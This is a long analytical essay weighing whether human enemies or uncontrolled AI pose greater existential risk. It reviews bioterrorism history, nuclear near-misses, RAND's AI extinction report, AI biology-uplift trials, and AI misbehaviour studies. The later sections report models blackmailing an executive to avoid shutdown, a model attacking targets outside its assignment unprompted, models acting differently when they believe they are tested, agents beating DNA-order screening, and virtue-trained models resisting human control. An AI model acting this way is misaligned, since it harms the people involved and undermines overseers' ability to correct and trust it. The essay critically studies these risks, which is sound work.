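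Aum Shinrikyo came closer than almost any other known group to being the enemy that Deutsch describes. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult had to bring about the apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. According to *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), the cult turned to violence after he failed to win a seat in the Japanese parliament. It tried to obtain chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the toll at thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured. An earlier sarin attack, in Matsumoto in 1994, killed eight people.

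Few violent groups have had as many resources as Aum. It had around 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia, and estimates of its wealth ran to hundreds of millions of dollars. Its recruits included scientists and doctors from good universities. Yet it fell far short of its goal, which *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) describes as wiping out all of humanity except the cult's own several thousand members.

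Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks killed nobody, as far as anyone knows. The most detailed account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, which draws on interviews with leading members, some of them on death row. Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, explained in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a trained chemist can largely follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes a feel for laboratory work. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, adds that the cult kept trying despite repeated failure. It lacked skill rather than determination, and the police did not raid its buildings until two days after the Tokyo attack.

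In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and members of Congress. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, who had killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. Investigators thought he wanted to rescue a troubled vaccine programme he had worked on. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker did not want to destroy civilization, and he had acquired his skills and the anthrax in a biodefence programme.

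Bleek counts Aum and the letters as the only two known attempts by anyone outside a government to make and spread an airborne biological weapon. The cult had plenty of money but failed, while the sender of the letters evidently had expertise and succeeded. This suggests that skill has been harder to get than money, though two cases can't establish a rule. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* says Aum's failure matters a great deal to assessments of bioterrorism because there are so few other cases.

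Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people find hard to put into words. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. But Danzig already thought that written instructions were a great help in chemistry, so this example is weak evidence about work with living organisms. Their discussion of efforts to document biological procedures is more relevant. If written instructions or an AI model can replace practice, Aum's failure is a poor guide to what a similar group could do now.

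Kallenborn and Ackerman find some reassurance in the attackers' motives. They accept that a few individuals will want to exterminate humanity, but for now an attack on that scale would be much harder for one person than for a group, and a group needs a shared ideology. They consider three plausible. Some people believe that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it, and others that humanity must disappear for the sake of other species. The third is an extreme form of negative utilitarianism, a moral theory that gives priority to reducing suffering, whose followers could see ending all human life as merciful. They have not seen any violent group openly adopt this third ideology. They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term, though it is theoretically possible.

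### States with greater means and narrower aims

Governments have had far more success with such weapons. In the 1930s the Japanese army set up a biological warfare organisation in occupied Manchuria, whose best-known branch was Unit 731. It had several thousand staff, killed thousands of prisoners in experiments, and spread plague and other diseases in Chinese towns. Estimates of Chinese deaths from these attacks range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand, and even the lowest is far more than Aum and the anthrax letters killed together.

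Deutsch gave this programme as an example of what bad actors do, and few people would object to calling Unit 731 an enemy of civilization. But the Japanese government wanted to win a war and rule an empire, so it had no use for a disease that would spread without limit and kill its own soldiers and subjects too.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest bioweapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. Some of its scientists later said they had believed that the United States was also cheating. Western governments began to grasp the programme's size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Nobody has shown that the Soviet Union used these weapons in war. The programme existed to threaten or fight particular enemies, and its leaders expected to survive any such conflict.

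The organisations in this record with the greatest means had limited aims, and the one group that wanted nearly unlimited destruction had few means by comparison. Deutsch's danger becomes existential if somebody has both the means and such aims, which could happen if someone like Asahara took control of a state or if a small group acquired a state's means. Most of the worry about growing knowledge concerns the small group, since states have so far generally wanted to survive.

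### Accidents and false alarms

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. The accident killed more than twice as many people as Aum's two sarin attacks and the anthrax letters combined.

A far larger disaster nearly began on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false, partly because a real attack was unlikely to start with so few missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered it. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) credits Petrov with preventing a full-scale nuclear exchange, along with Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who opposed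 firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. This may slightly overstate Petrov's role, since his job was to report what the system showed, and other people would have decided whether to launch. But they would have had only minutes to decide, at a time when Soviet leaders seriously feared an American attack.

The phrase "enemies of civilization" seems to fit these events only in part. Nobody at Sverdlovsk wanted to kill the people who lived near the plant, and if war had broken out in 1983, each government would have believed that it was defending itself. A defender of Deutsch could say that the phrase does fit, because the Soviet Union held the weapons and was a dictatorship hostile to open societies. This helps explain why the weapons existed.

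Open societies have made similar mistakes. In November 1979, American warning computers falsely showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Nielsen describes an earlier error in the 1954 test of a thermonuclear bomb on Bikini Atoll. The designers expected 6 megatons and got 15 because they had misjudged how one of the bomb's ingredients would behave. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation, and the number of deaths is still in dispute. Nielsen also discusses a 1946 investigation into whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. The physicists correctly concluded that it could not.

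Deutsch's emphasis on correcting errors fits these cases better than his sentence about enemies. The American designers were mistaken about nature, and a worse mistake could have killed far more people without anyone being hostile. If the danger includes errors like this, it comes from anyone who handles something powerful enough for one mistake to end humanity, not only from enemies.

### What the record cannot settle

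Humanity has never gone extinct, so there are no cases from which to estimate how often weapons, accidents or machines cause extinction. Vold and Harris observe that arguments about unprecedented risks must therefore be theoretical. History can show that certain people wanted to do enormous harm and that certain safeguards failed, but it can't show whether such intentions or failures could lead to human extinction.

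A long run of good luck is also weaker evidence than it looks. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear war has been the same every year. The chance of getting through 81 years without one would then be:

| Risk of nuclear war per year | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 2% |

The record is strong evidence against a 5 per cent yearly risk of nuclear war, but it is little help in distinguishing a risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent. Over the next two centuries, a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent would mean an 18 per cent chance of nuclear war, and 1 per cent would mean an 87 per cent chance.

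Extinction poses a further difficulty because nobody would be left to record it, whereas most nuclear wars would leave survivors. Any civilization that studies its past will therefore find that it has survived so far, whether it was safe or merely lucky. This survivor bias also affects the reassuring figure that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites for natural causes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate that such causes pose an extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year. Even if that is right, the estimate covers dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes, not inventions less than a century old.

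Kallenborn and Ackerman see a similar bias in studies of terrorism, because researchers can examine only failed attempts to destroy humanity, and a successful one might look quite different. They cite the Irish Republican Army's remark that it had to be lucky only once, while its targets had to be lucky every time.

The cost of past weapons isn't much help either. Nielsen notes that in 1900 the great powers could cause enormous bloodshed but couldn't threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, at the cost of a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. In 2026, he thinks, bioengineering has plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. If he is right, Aum's budget in the 1990s is a poor guide to what a cult could do in the 2030s. But falling costs don't show that smaller actors can afford to cause extinction. World-changing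 destruction is a much lower standard and may still leave billions of people alive.

### Famine after a nuclear war

Nuclear weapons most clearly illustrate the difference between catastrophe and extinction. In the worst forecasts, most deaths come from hunger. Smoke from burning cities and industrial sites rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight for years, so harvests fail in countries that no bomb has hit. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

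ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts these figures with the work of Reisner and colleagues, who predict that a nuclear war would produce and spread less soot, with less severe results. The dispute concerns an early step in the calculation, so if much less smoke reaches the upper atmosphere, the cooling, failed harvests and famine are all smaller too. Nobody can test this on a real city, and experts can't settle it by averaging the estimates, because the answer depends on what burns and how high the smoke rises.

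Even at the higher estimate of five billion deaths, roughly three billion of the people alive today would survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh warns that a nuclear war would still severely weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. Countries have cut their nuclear arsenals from a peak of more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500. On present evidence, the best-known weapons of mass destruction could cause the worst disaster in human history without causing human extinction.

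### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, RAND, an American research organisation that helped develop Cold War nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to refute it.

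The team examined three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch every warhead in the world. People are too numerous and too widely scattered, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.
- **Pathogens.** They thought that several pathogens together could probably kill nearly everyone they reached. The difficulty for the AI would be the communities that cut themselves off when they saw what was happening. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report does not call this a likely extinction risk, but does not rule it out.
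- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Ordinary climate change did not seem to them an extinction threat. But there are industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them could make the Earth uninhabitable, so the team considered this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, though it was unclear what part AI would play.

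RAND's method is better at refuting the hypothesis than at confirming it, because one convincing scenario would refute it, but no number of failed scenarios could prove that an AI has no other way to cause human extinction. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to these three fields. That objection is fair, although critics who rely on methods nobody can describe make their own position untestable.

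Vermeer's figures show how hard it would be to kill the last survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. To leave only 5,000 out of eight billion, an attack would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent. These figures are a little too reassuring, because one survivor in 10,000 means a single person in a small town, and such people might never find one another. But an island or a remote valley that the disease never reached would still have its whole population, and an attacker trying to cause extinction would have to go there.

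This is why RAND's requirements for an AI to cause extinction are so demanding. The AI would have to acquire that objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, and persuade or deceive people into helping it and keeping its secret. Finally, it would have to keep working without human maintainers, since it would have more to do after society had collapsed. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any of these four capabilities would fail. At present, the electricity supply and data centres would stop soon after the people who run them died, so an AI that killed most of humanity would probably shut itself down. But Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

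### Why an extinction might need someone to finish it

If a single attack would almost certainly leave survivors, extinction may require an agent that keeps attacking until nobody is left. Human attackers are badly suited to this because they can die from their own weapon and depend on the society they are destroying for food, fuel and transport.

Most of them also want some people to survive. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe RISE, a radical environmental group that hoped to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries. Aum planned to spare its own members. Vermeer estimates that several thousand people might be enough to revive the species, so humanity might have survived even if Aum had fully succeeded, although almost everything people value about their civilization would have been lost.

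An AI might not have these weaknesses. It would not catch a disease, and if machines could one day run power stations, factories and robots by themselves, it would not need people to survive. Persistence is therefore one of the better reasons to treat AI as a distinct danger. Human history shows how persistence can cause extinctions. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that infectious disease contributed to only 3.7 per cent of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Humans, by contrast, have wiped out many species, usually without wanting to exterminate them, by continuing to hunt them and take over their habitats until they could not survive.

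The analogy raises a problem for RAND's first requirement, that the AI must have extinction as its objective. Vermeer bases this requirement on his team's finding that none of the scenarios it studied could happen by accident. But an AI could also cause extinction through indifference. ÓhÉigeartaigh suggests, for example, that it could alter the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes. RAND's conclusion about intent is more convincing for the weapons it studied than for an AI that already controls the planet.

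The Existential Risk Observatory bases its main objection on this difference. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, with some nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that won control in this way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. A reader of the reply objected that this changes the subject, since RAND had asked only about methods that could kill everyone. But control surely makes killing easier, as many genocides have shown.

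But Rotterdam is a poor measure of how much force an AI would need. A German army was already inside the country, and the Dutch surrendered to occupiers who wanted them as taxpayers and workers. Britain lost around 40,000 civilians in the Blitz and fought on. People who thought an AI meant to exterminate them would have even less reason to give up. The objection is stronger without the arithmetic, because RAND tests whether an AI could kill everyone while people are still free to flee and hide, and an AI that had taken power gradually might never have to kill people under those conditions.

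A weapon can keep doing harm without an agent directing it, though. The gases in RAND's third scenario would go on heating the Earth long after their makers had died, and the hypothetical mirror bacteria that alarmed scientists could spread on their own. A human enemy using either one would not have to outlive the attack. So far as anyone knows, neither weapon exists, and producing enough of the gases would take a huge industrial operation that somebody would have to hide for years. But these examples show that extinction does not logically require an AI, and a defender of Deutsch could reasonably say that growing knowledge may one day provide an easier way to cause it.

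Human attackers could also contribute to a catastrophe caused by an uncontrolled AI. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine a government that responds to a terrorist attack by hastily removing a superintelligence's safeguards so that it can hunt down the culprits. The superintelligence could then become a threat itself.

### A collapse with no recovery

Human enemies could cause an existential catastrophe without killing everyone. An engineered pandemic or a nuclear war would be enough if it destroyed civilization and nobody ever rebuilt it, so the number of survivors is not a full measure of the danger. RAND's report adds that a small, weakened population would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster.

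There is a good case for expecting recovery. Survivors would inherit books, tools, domesticated plants and animals, and ruins full of refined metal. People in several parts of the world independently invented farming without any of these. Survivors might also have long enough to rebuild. If they faced only the natural risk that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate for earlier humans, their chance of dying out would be just over 1 per cent over 10,000 years, which is about how long it took people to get from the first farms to the present day.

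But these survivors might face problems that people 10,000 years ago did not, such as a damaged climate, a disease still circulating or land too contaminated to farm. Earlier generations have burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, which could make a second industrial revolution slower or more difficult. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites Baum's warning that the historical estimate leaves out how natural threats would interact with the fragility of modern civilization. People who depend on fuel and fertiliser to farm may cope worse with a cold decade than hunters would.

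Nobody knows how likely such a permanent collapse is, but the answer matters a great deal when comparing weapons with AI. If recovery is almost certain, an agent that persists is much more dangerous to humanity's future than one that strikes once, which favours the view that uncontrolled AI is the distinct danger. If a single attack could end civilization for good, the attacker would need neither superhuman intelligence nor a way to survive, and Deutsch's concern about human enemies would be justified even if most people survived.

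## Experiments on weapons help and on disobedient AI

Researchers can't test the end of civilization directly, but they can test smaller questions that bear on it. One is whether AI helps an unskilled person do the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon, at which Aum Shinrikyo failed despite its money and determination. Another is whether an AI system will do something harmful without being asked.

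### A trial with 153 novices

Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the best measurement of it in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could search the internet but not use AI. The other could also use the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the classifiers that companies normally use to block dangerous exchanges.

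The participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial involved a harmless virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or told them which materials to choose.

The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes it in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as the largest and longest of its kind.

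AI did seem to help with parts of the work. The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (68.8 per cent versus 55.3 per cent) and took about six fewer days. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

Nine successes in total are too few to show whether AI helps people finish. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. A difference that large would have been easy to see, but with so few people finishing, the trial could easily miss a smaller one. If AI almost doubled a novice's chance, from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would detect the effect only 36 per cent of the time, by the researchers' own calculation.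 If AI raised the chance to about 17 per cent, the trial would still miss the effect about one time in four.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. From this they estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might hinder novices somewhat or more than double their chances, though the probability that it helps is 85.5 per cent under this model. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, which makes it weaker evidence than the main measure. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI models of mid-2025 made the average novice ten times better at laboratory work.

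Small gains could in principle compound over a long project, but the trial gives no sign that they did. Three successive gains of 1.42 would multiply to about 2.9, while the gain estimated with the same model for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32, with an upper limit of 2.35.

The result surprised specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), who had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, against 12 per cent of the other group. In a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, one of the people who ran the trial says that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result.

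He also warns that the trial addresses only one threat, a novice who needs help at the bench. The work was easier in some ways than it would be for a real attacker, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But the trial may also understate the danger, because a determined attacker could spend longer than eight weeks and might learn to use AI better than these volunteers, 40 per cent of whom never showed the models a picture of their work.

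### Good answers and failed experiments

AI looks far more dangerous in tests done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four sets with expert results, novices with AI also beat experts working without it. Part of that advantage may come from time, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Almost 90 per cent of the novices reported little difficulty in getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards.

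The novices seem to have been less capable than the AI models helping them. One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives average scores of 22 per cent for leading specialists and 28 per cent for novices with AI. The latest models, working alone, scored between 55 and 61 per cent. Those models are newer than the ones the novices used, but Zhang and colleagues also found that models alone often did better than the novices they were helping.

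*ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that the leading AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, match or exceed human experts on tasks that combine biology with programming. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, reports that agents outperformed the median expert even on a test of evading the checks on orders for synthetic DNA. People hope these checks will help make up for weak safeguards on the models themselves.

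Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that Danzig thought Aum's biologists lacked, may explain why such capable models did so little for novices in the laboratory. If so, better text would not have helped them much. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a healthy dish of cells looks like and how to handle it.

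The other explanation is that the advice was often wrong. Hong and colleagues saw this in the DNA assembly task, where models frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could seldom tell. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, working for the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). They confirmed that bad advice was common and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also showed that a model from 2026 made the right recommendations where one from mid-2025 had made the wrong ones.

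These explanations lead to different predictions. People need practice to acquire tacit knowledge, however good the models become, but developers will probably keep reducing the number of wrong answers. If bad advice caused most of the failures, the same trial with models from late 2026 might show a much larger effect. That remains a guess, because people can fail at an experiment even with correct advice, and no one has yet published results from a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

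### The developers' thresholds and who checks them

AI companies don't wait for trials like this before releasing a model. According to METR's commentary, they usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, whereas the trial took a team of four over a year and cost $1.9 million. Several companies have instead set thresholds, levels of capability that require stronger safeguards.

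A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. In July 2025 the company began to treat its ChatGPT agent as High, saying this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the system had reached that level. Two months earlier, Anthropic had introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to that decision, and that earlier trials of this kind had only about 8 to 10 participants. By 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had reached its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not its separate threshold for novel ones.

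OpenAI's rating is compatible with the result of the laboratory trial, because OpenAI said only that it couldn't rule out dangerous help, and a trial that would usually miss a doubling of the success rate can't rule it out either. The rating is a decision about how to act under uncertainty, so it doesn't prove that AI has already put biological weapons within a novice's reach. Anthropic's judgement about known weapons goes further and is harder to reconcile with the trial, though it concerns later models.

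The threshold for novel weapons matters more for existential risk. The deliberate release of a known pathogen could be a global catastrophe, but humanity has survived every disease so far, so extinction would probably require something new.

Experts are more likely than novices to create something new, but there is less evidence about them. In its 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to plan responses to tasks about catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with AI averaged 64% of the available marks and those with only the internet averaged 37%, although even the best plans were not fully workable. METR's commentary calls for trials of experts to begin now, but says they will be much harder to run. Teams of specialists are harder to recruit than students, and an invention can't be marked against a known correct answer.

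Companies decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold, though outsiders supply some of the evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write laboratory procedures for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. This finding is evidence of what the models know, but it is not an independent judgment of whether the companies rated them correctly.

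The outsiders aren't always financially independent either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, helped pay for the trial by Hong and colleagues and had a seat on its advisory board, though it had no authority over the design. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of its two tasks is to make sure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Two-thirds of its budget may come from the companies whose models create that concern.

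A company can also choose a comparison that makes its own model look safe. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either Reflection's Beam or a competing model, Kimi K3. Plans made with Beam scored lower on a marking scheme that two outside specialists helped design. This helps show whether Beam's release would make matters worse, but the company compared Beam with another AI and not with having no AI. If every developer only had to show that its model was no more helpful than the most helpful one available, every model could pass and still be dangerous. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

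### Blackmail and an attack nobody requested

In all of these trials, the intention comes from a human. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* points out that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project on its own. To test whether AI systems will do lesser kinds of harm unasked, researchers put them in simulated situations where misbehaving would be useful.

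The best-known example is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. It tested 16 leading models from several companies. In the main experiment, each model had a harmless business goal and control of an email account at a fictional company. From the emails, the model could learn that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him 96 times, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 times each, and DeepSeek-R1 79 times.

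When the researchers changed the story so that nobody threatened to replace the model and the company's plans did not conflict with the model's goal, blackmail almost disappeared. Direct instructions not to behave this way made it less common but did not eliminate it. So the models blackmailed people much more often when it would protect their position or their goal, roughly as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, and they did it even though no person in the story had asked them to.

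In September 2026 AISI reported a test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model. The model had an assignment in a fully simulated computer network, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off. In 29.2 per cent of runs it attacked targets outside its assignment, unprompted. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs.

Astra's rate is more than four times as high, but Astra isn't necessarily more inclined to disobey, because the rate also depends on whether a model is able to carry out the attacks it attempts. If both models tried in 40 per cent of runs, Astra would reach its rate by succeeding in about three-quarters of its attempts, and Sol by succeeding in about one-sixth. Greater skill alone could then explain the entire difference. Which explanation is right wouldn't matter to the victims of a real attack, but it matters to developers, because training a model to respect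 limits works differently from restricting what it can do.

Testing without the classifiers makes sense if the aim is to learn how the model itself behaves. But the results are weaker evidence about the product most people use, where the classifiers might stop an attack before it does any damage.

### Chimpanzees and motives

In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, who themselves work at AISI, published *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique of research on AI scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan, she signed "water" and then "bird", and some observers thought she had invented a new word. She may simply have been pointing out some water and a bird. Researchers who studied films of another chimpanzee, Nim, concluded that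 he had largely been imitating his trainers.

Summerfield and colleagues think research on AI risks repeating these mistakes. They say it relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks a proper comparison, and has no clear theory of what scheming is. They also object to describing a program's output in terms that imply human motives. The scenarios can be highly contrived, and a model trained on many stories about rogue computers may continue a familiar plot. The blackmail experiment fits this description well, because the researchers invented the executive's affair and the imminent shutdown, and gave the model few ways other than blackmail to protect its goal.

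A model's statement that it must avoid being replaced does not prove that it wants to survive. Grey and Segerie's definition of deception sets a more demanding test. They say a system deceives when its output doesn't match what its internal representations suggest, and that an observer's surprise at its behaviour is not enough. Someone who reads only the text cannot establish such a mismatch.

Defenders of these experiments accept part of the criticism. Anthropic described its scenarios as artificial and said in 2025 that it had seen no such behaviour in real use, though AI agents have since acted without permission on real systems. The experiments were meant to discover whether models would behave this way under pressure and, like car crash tests, they don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

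An AI system can do harm even if it is only playing a part. If it continues a story about blackmail while it has access to a real email account, a real person receives the threat. This argument is persuasive about the harm from a single act, but it gives weaker support to the larger claim that AI might pursue power for years, because a system that is only playing a part could stop as soon as the situation changed. To support the larger claim, researchers would have to show that a goal persists across many situations, including ones that don't resemble a familiar plot.

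The complaint about missing comparisons applies less to *Agentic Misalignment* than to some other work, because the researchers varied the threat and the conflict of goals. One of their comparisons suggests that an obviously artificial test could make a model look safer than it is. They asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of runs where it stated that it was in a test. This pattern fits Carlsmith's worry that AI might behave better during an inspection, but it doesn't prove that the model's belief caused the difference, since the researchers were again relying on what the model wrote.

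The models in these experiments acted against the people they were supposed to serve, apparently without the kind of creativity that Deutsch thinks disobedience requires. They therefore fit neither of his two categories, the obedient tool and the creative person.

### Training for virtue or for subordination

Developers who worry about disobedience might train their models to be more obedient, but an obedient model is also more useful to a criminal. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) ran experiments to look for this conflict. They used constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a set of principles called a constitution. An AI model criticises and revises answers to fit these principles, and the developers train the final model on the revised answers.

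They wrote one constitution for a virtuous agent, drawing on Aristotle's ethics. It emphasises honesty, temperance and justice, but also autonomy, dignity and a sense of self-worth. They based a second on Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave", who takes his aims from someone else. Under this constitution, the AI should recognise and obey human authority and accept the role it has been given. A third describes a generic helpful and harmless assistant.

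The researchers tested how easily people could misuse the trained models by giving them harmful requests, such as for help with weapons, cybercrime or harassment. They measured what they call existential risk in several ways. In one, they asked whether a model would endorse 779 statements about topics such as acquiring power or escaping human monitoring. In another, they gave larger models simulated jobs and let them find out that their employer planned, for instance, to replace them or require human approval for their actions.

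In a small model, the three constitutions had these effects:

| Constitution | Attitudes that conflict with human control | Help with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | Most common | Least |
| Generic | Less common | About as little as the virtuous model |
| Subordinate | Least common by far | Most |

The contrast between virtuous and subordinate training also appeared in two larger models, and in what the models did as well as what they endorsed. Adding virtuous training to the generic model raised its risk score but did not make it more helpful to criminals. Adding subordinate training lowered the score and made the model more willing to do harm on request.

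Del Pinal and colleagues explain the second effect by saying that a model that obeys people in authority against its own judgement will also obey them when they have bad intentions. This supports the part of Deutsch's 2019 sentence that includes enslaved minds among the weapons an enemy of civilization might use. It also agrees with Nielsen's point that perfect obedience would not make a powerful system safe.

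However, the title overstates what the experiment can establish. In the simulated jobs, the risk score counts every action that opposes the employer's decision, from blackmailing a manager to asking him to reconsider, although an employee who asks for reconsideration is not usually a danger to her company. The researchers say that their scores don't show what such an AI would ultimately want or how it would treat people. They call the attitudes an existential risk only on the assumption that an extremely capable AI has them.

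A model trained to value its autonomy unsurprisingly endorses statements in favour of autonomy, but this happened even when the training examples were ordinary harmful requests unrelated to shutdown or oversight. A developer could therefore train a model to refuse harmful requests for the right reasons and unintentionally make it less willing to accept correction.

It is less clear whether developers must choose between these dangers. The generic model was about as hard to misuse as the virtuous one and scored lower on existential risk, so this kind of virtue added risk with no obvious gain in safety. Refusing to help with a weapon is also different from refusing to be switched off. Developers could write a constitution that requires a model to refuse weapons help but accept being switched off, much as a conscientious objector won't fight but doesn't stop the army from dismissing him. Del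 Pinal and colleagues recommend testing other constitutions.

They would reply that a truly subordinate role might be bad for the AI, if it can fare well or badly at all. On their Aristotelian view, an intelligent agent flourishes only if it can pursue its own projects and demand reasons from anyone who interferes. Deutsch wants to give AGIs this freedom. The experiment fits his expectation that a mind with its own values can refuse to serve an evil master. But it does not support his confidence that such a mind would be no more dangerous than a human one, because teaching these models virtue made them resist human control more.

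### Capability and tendency

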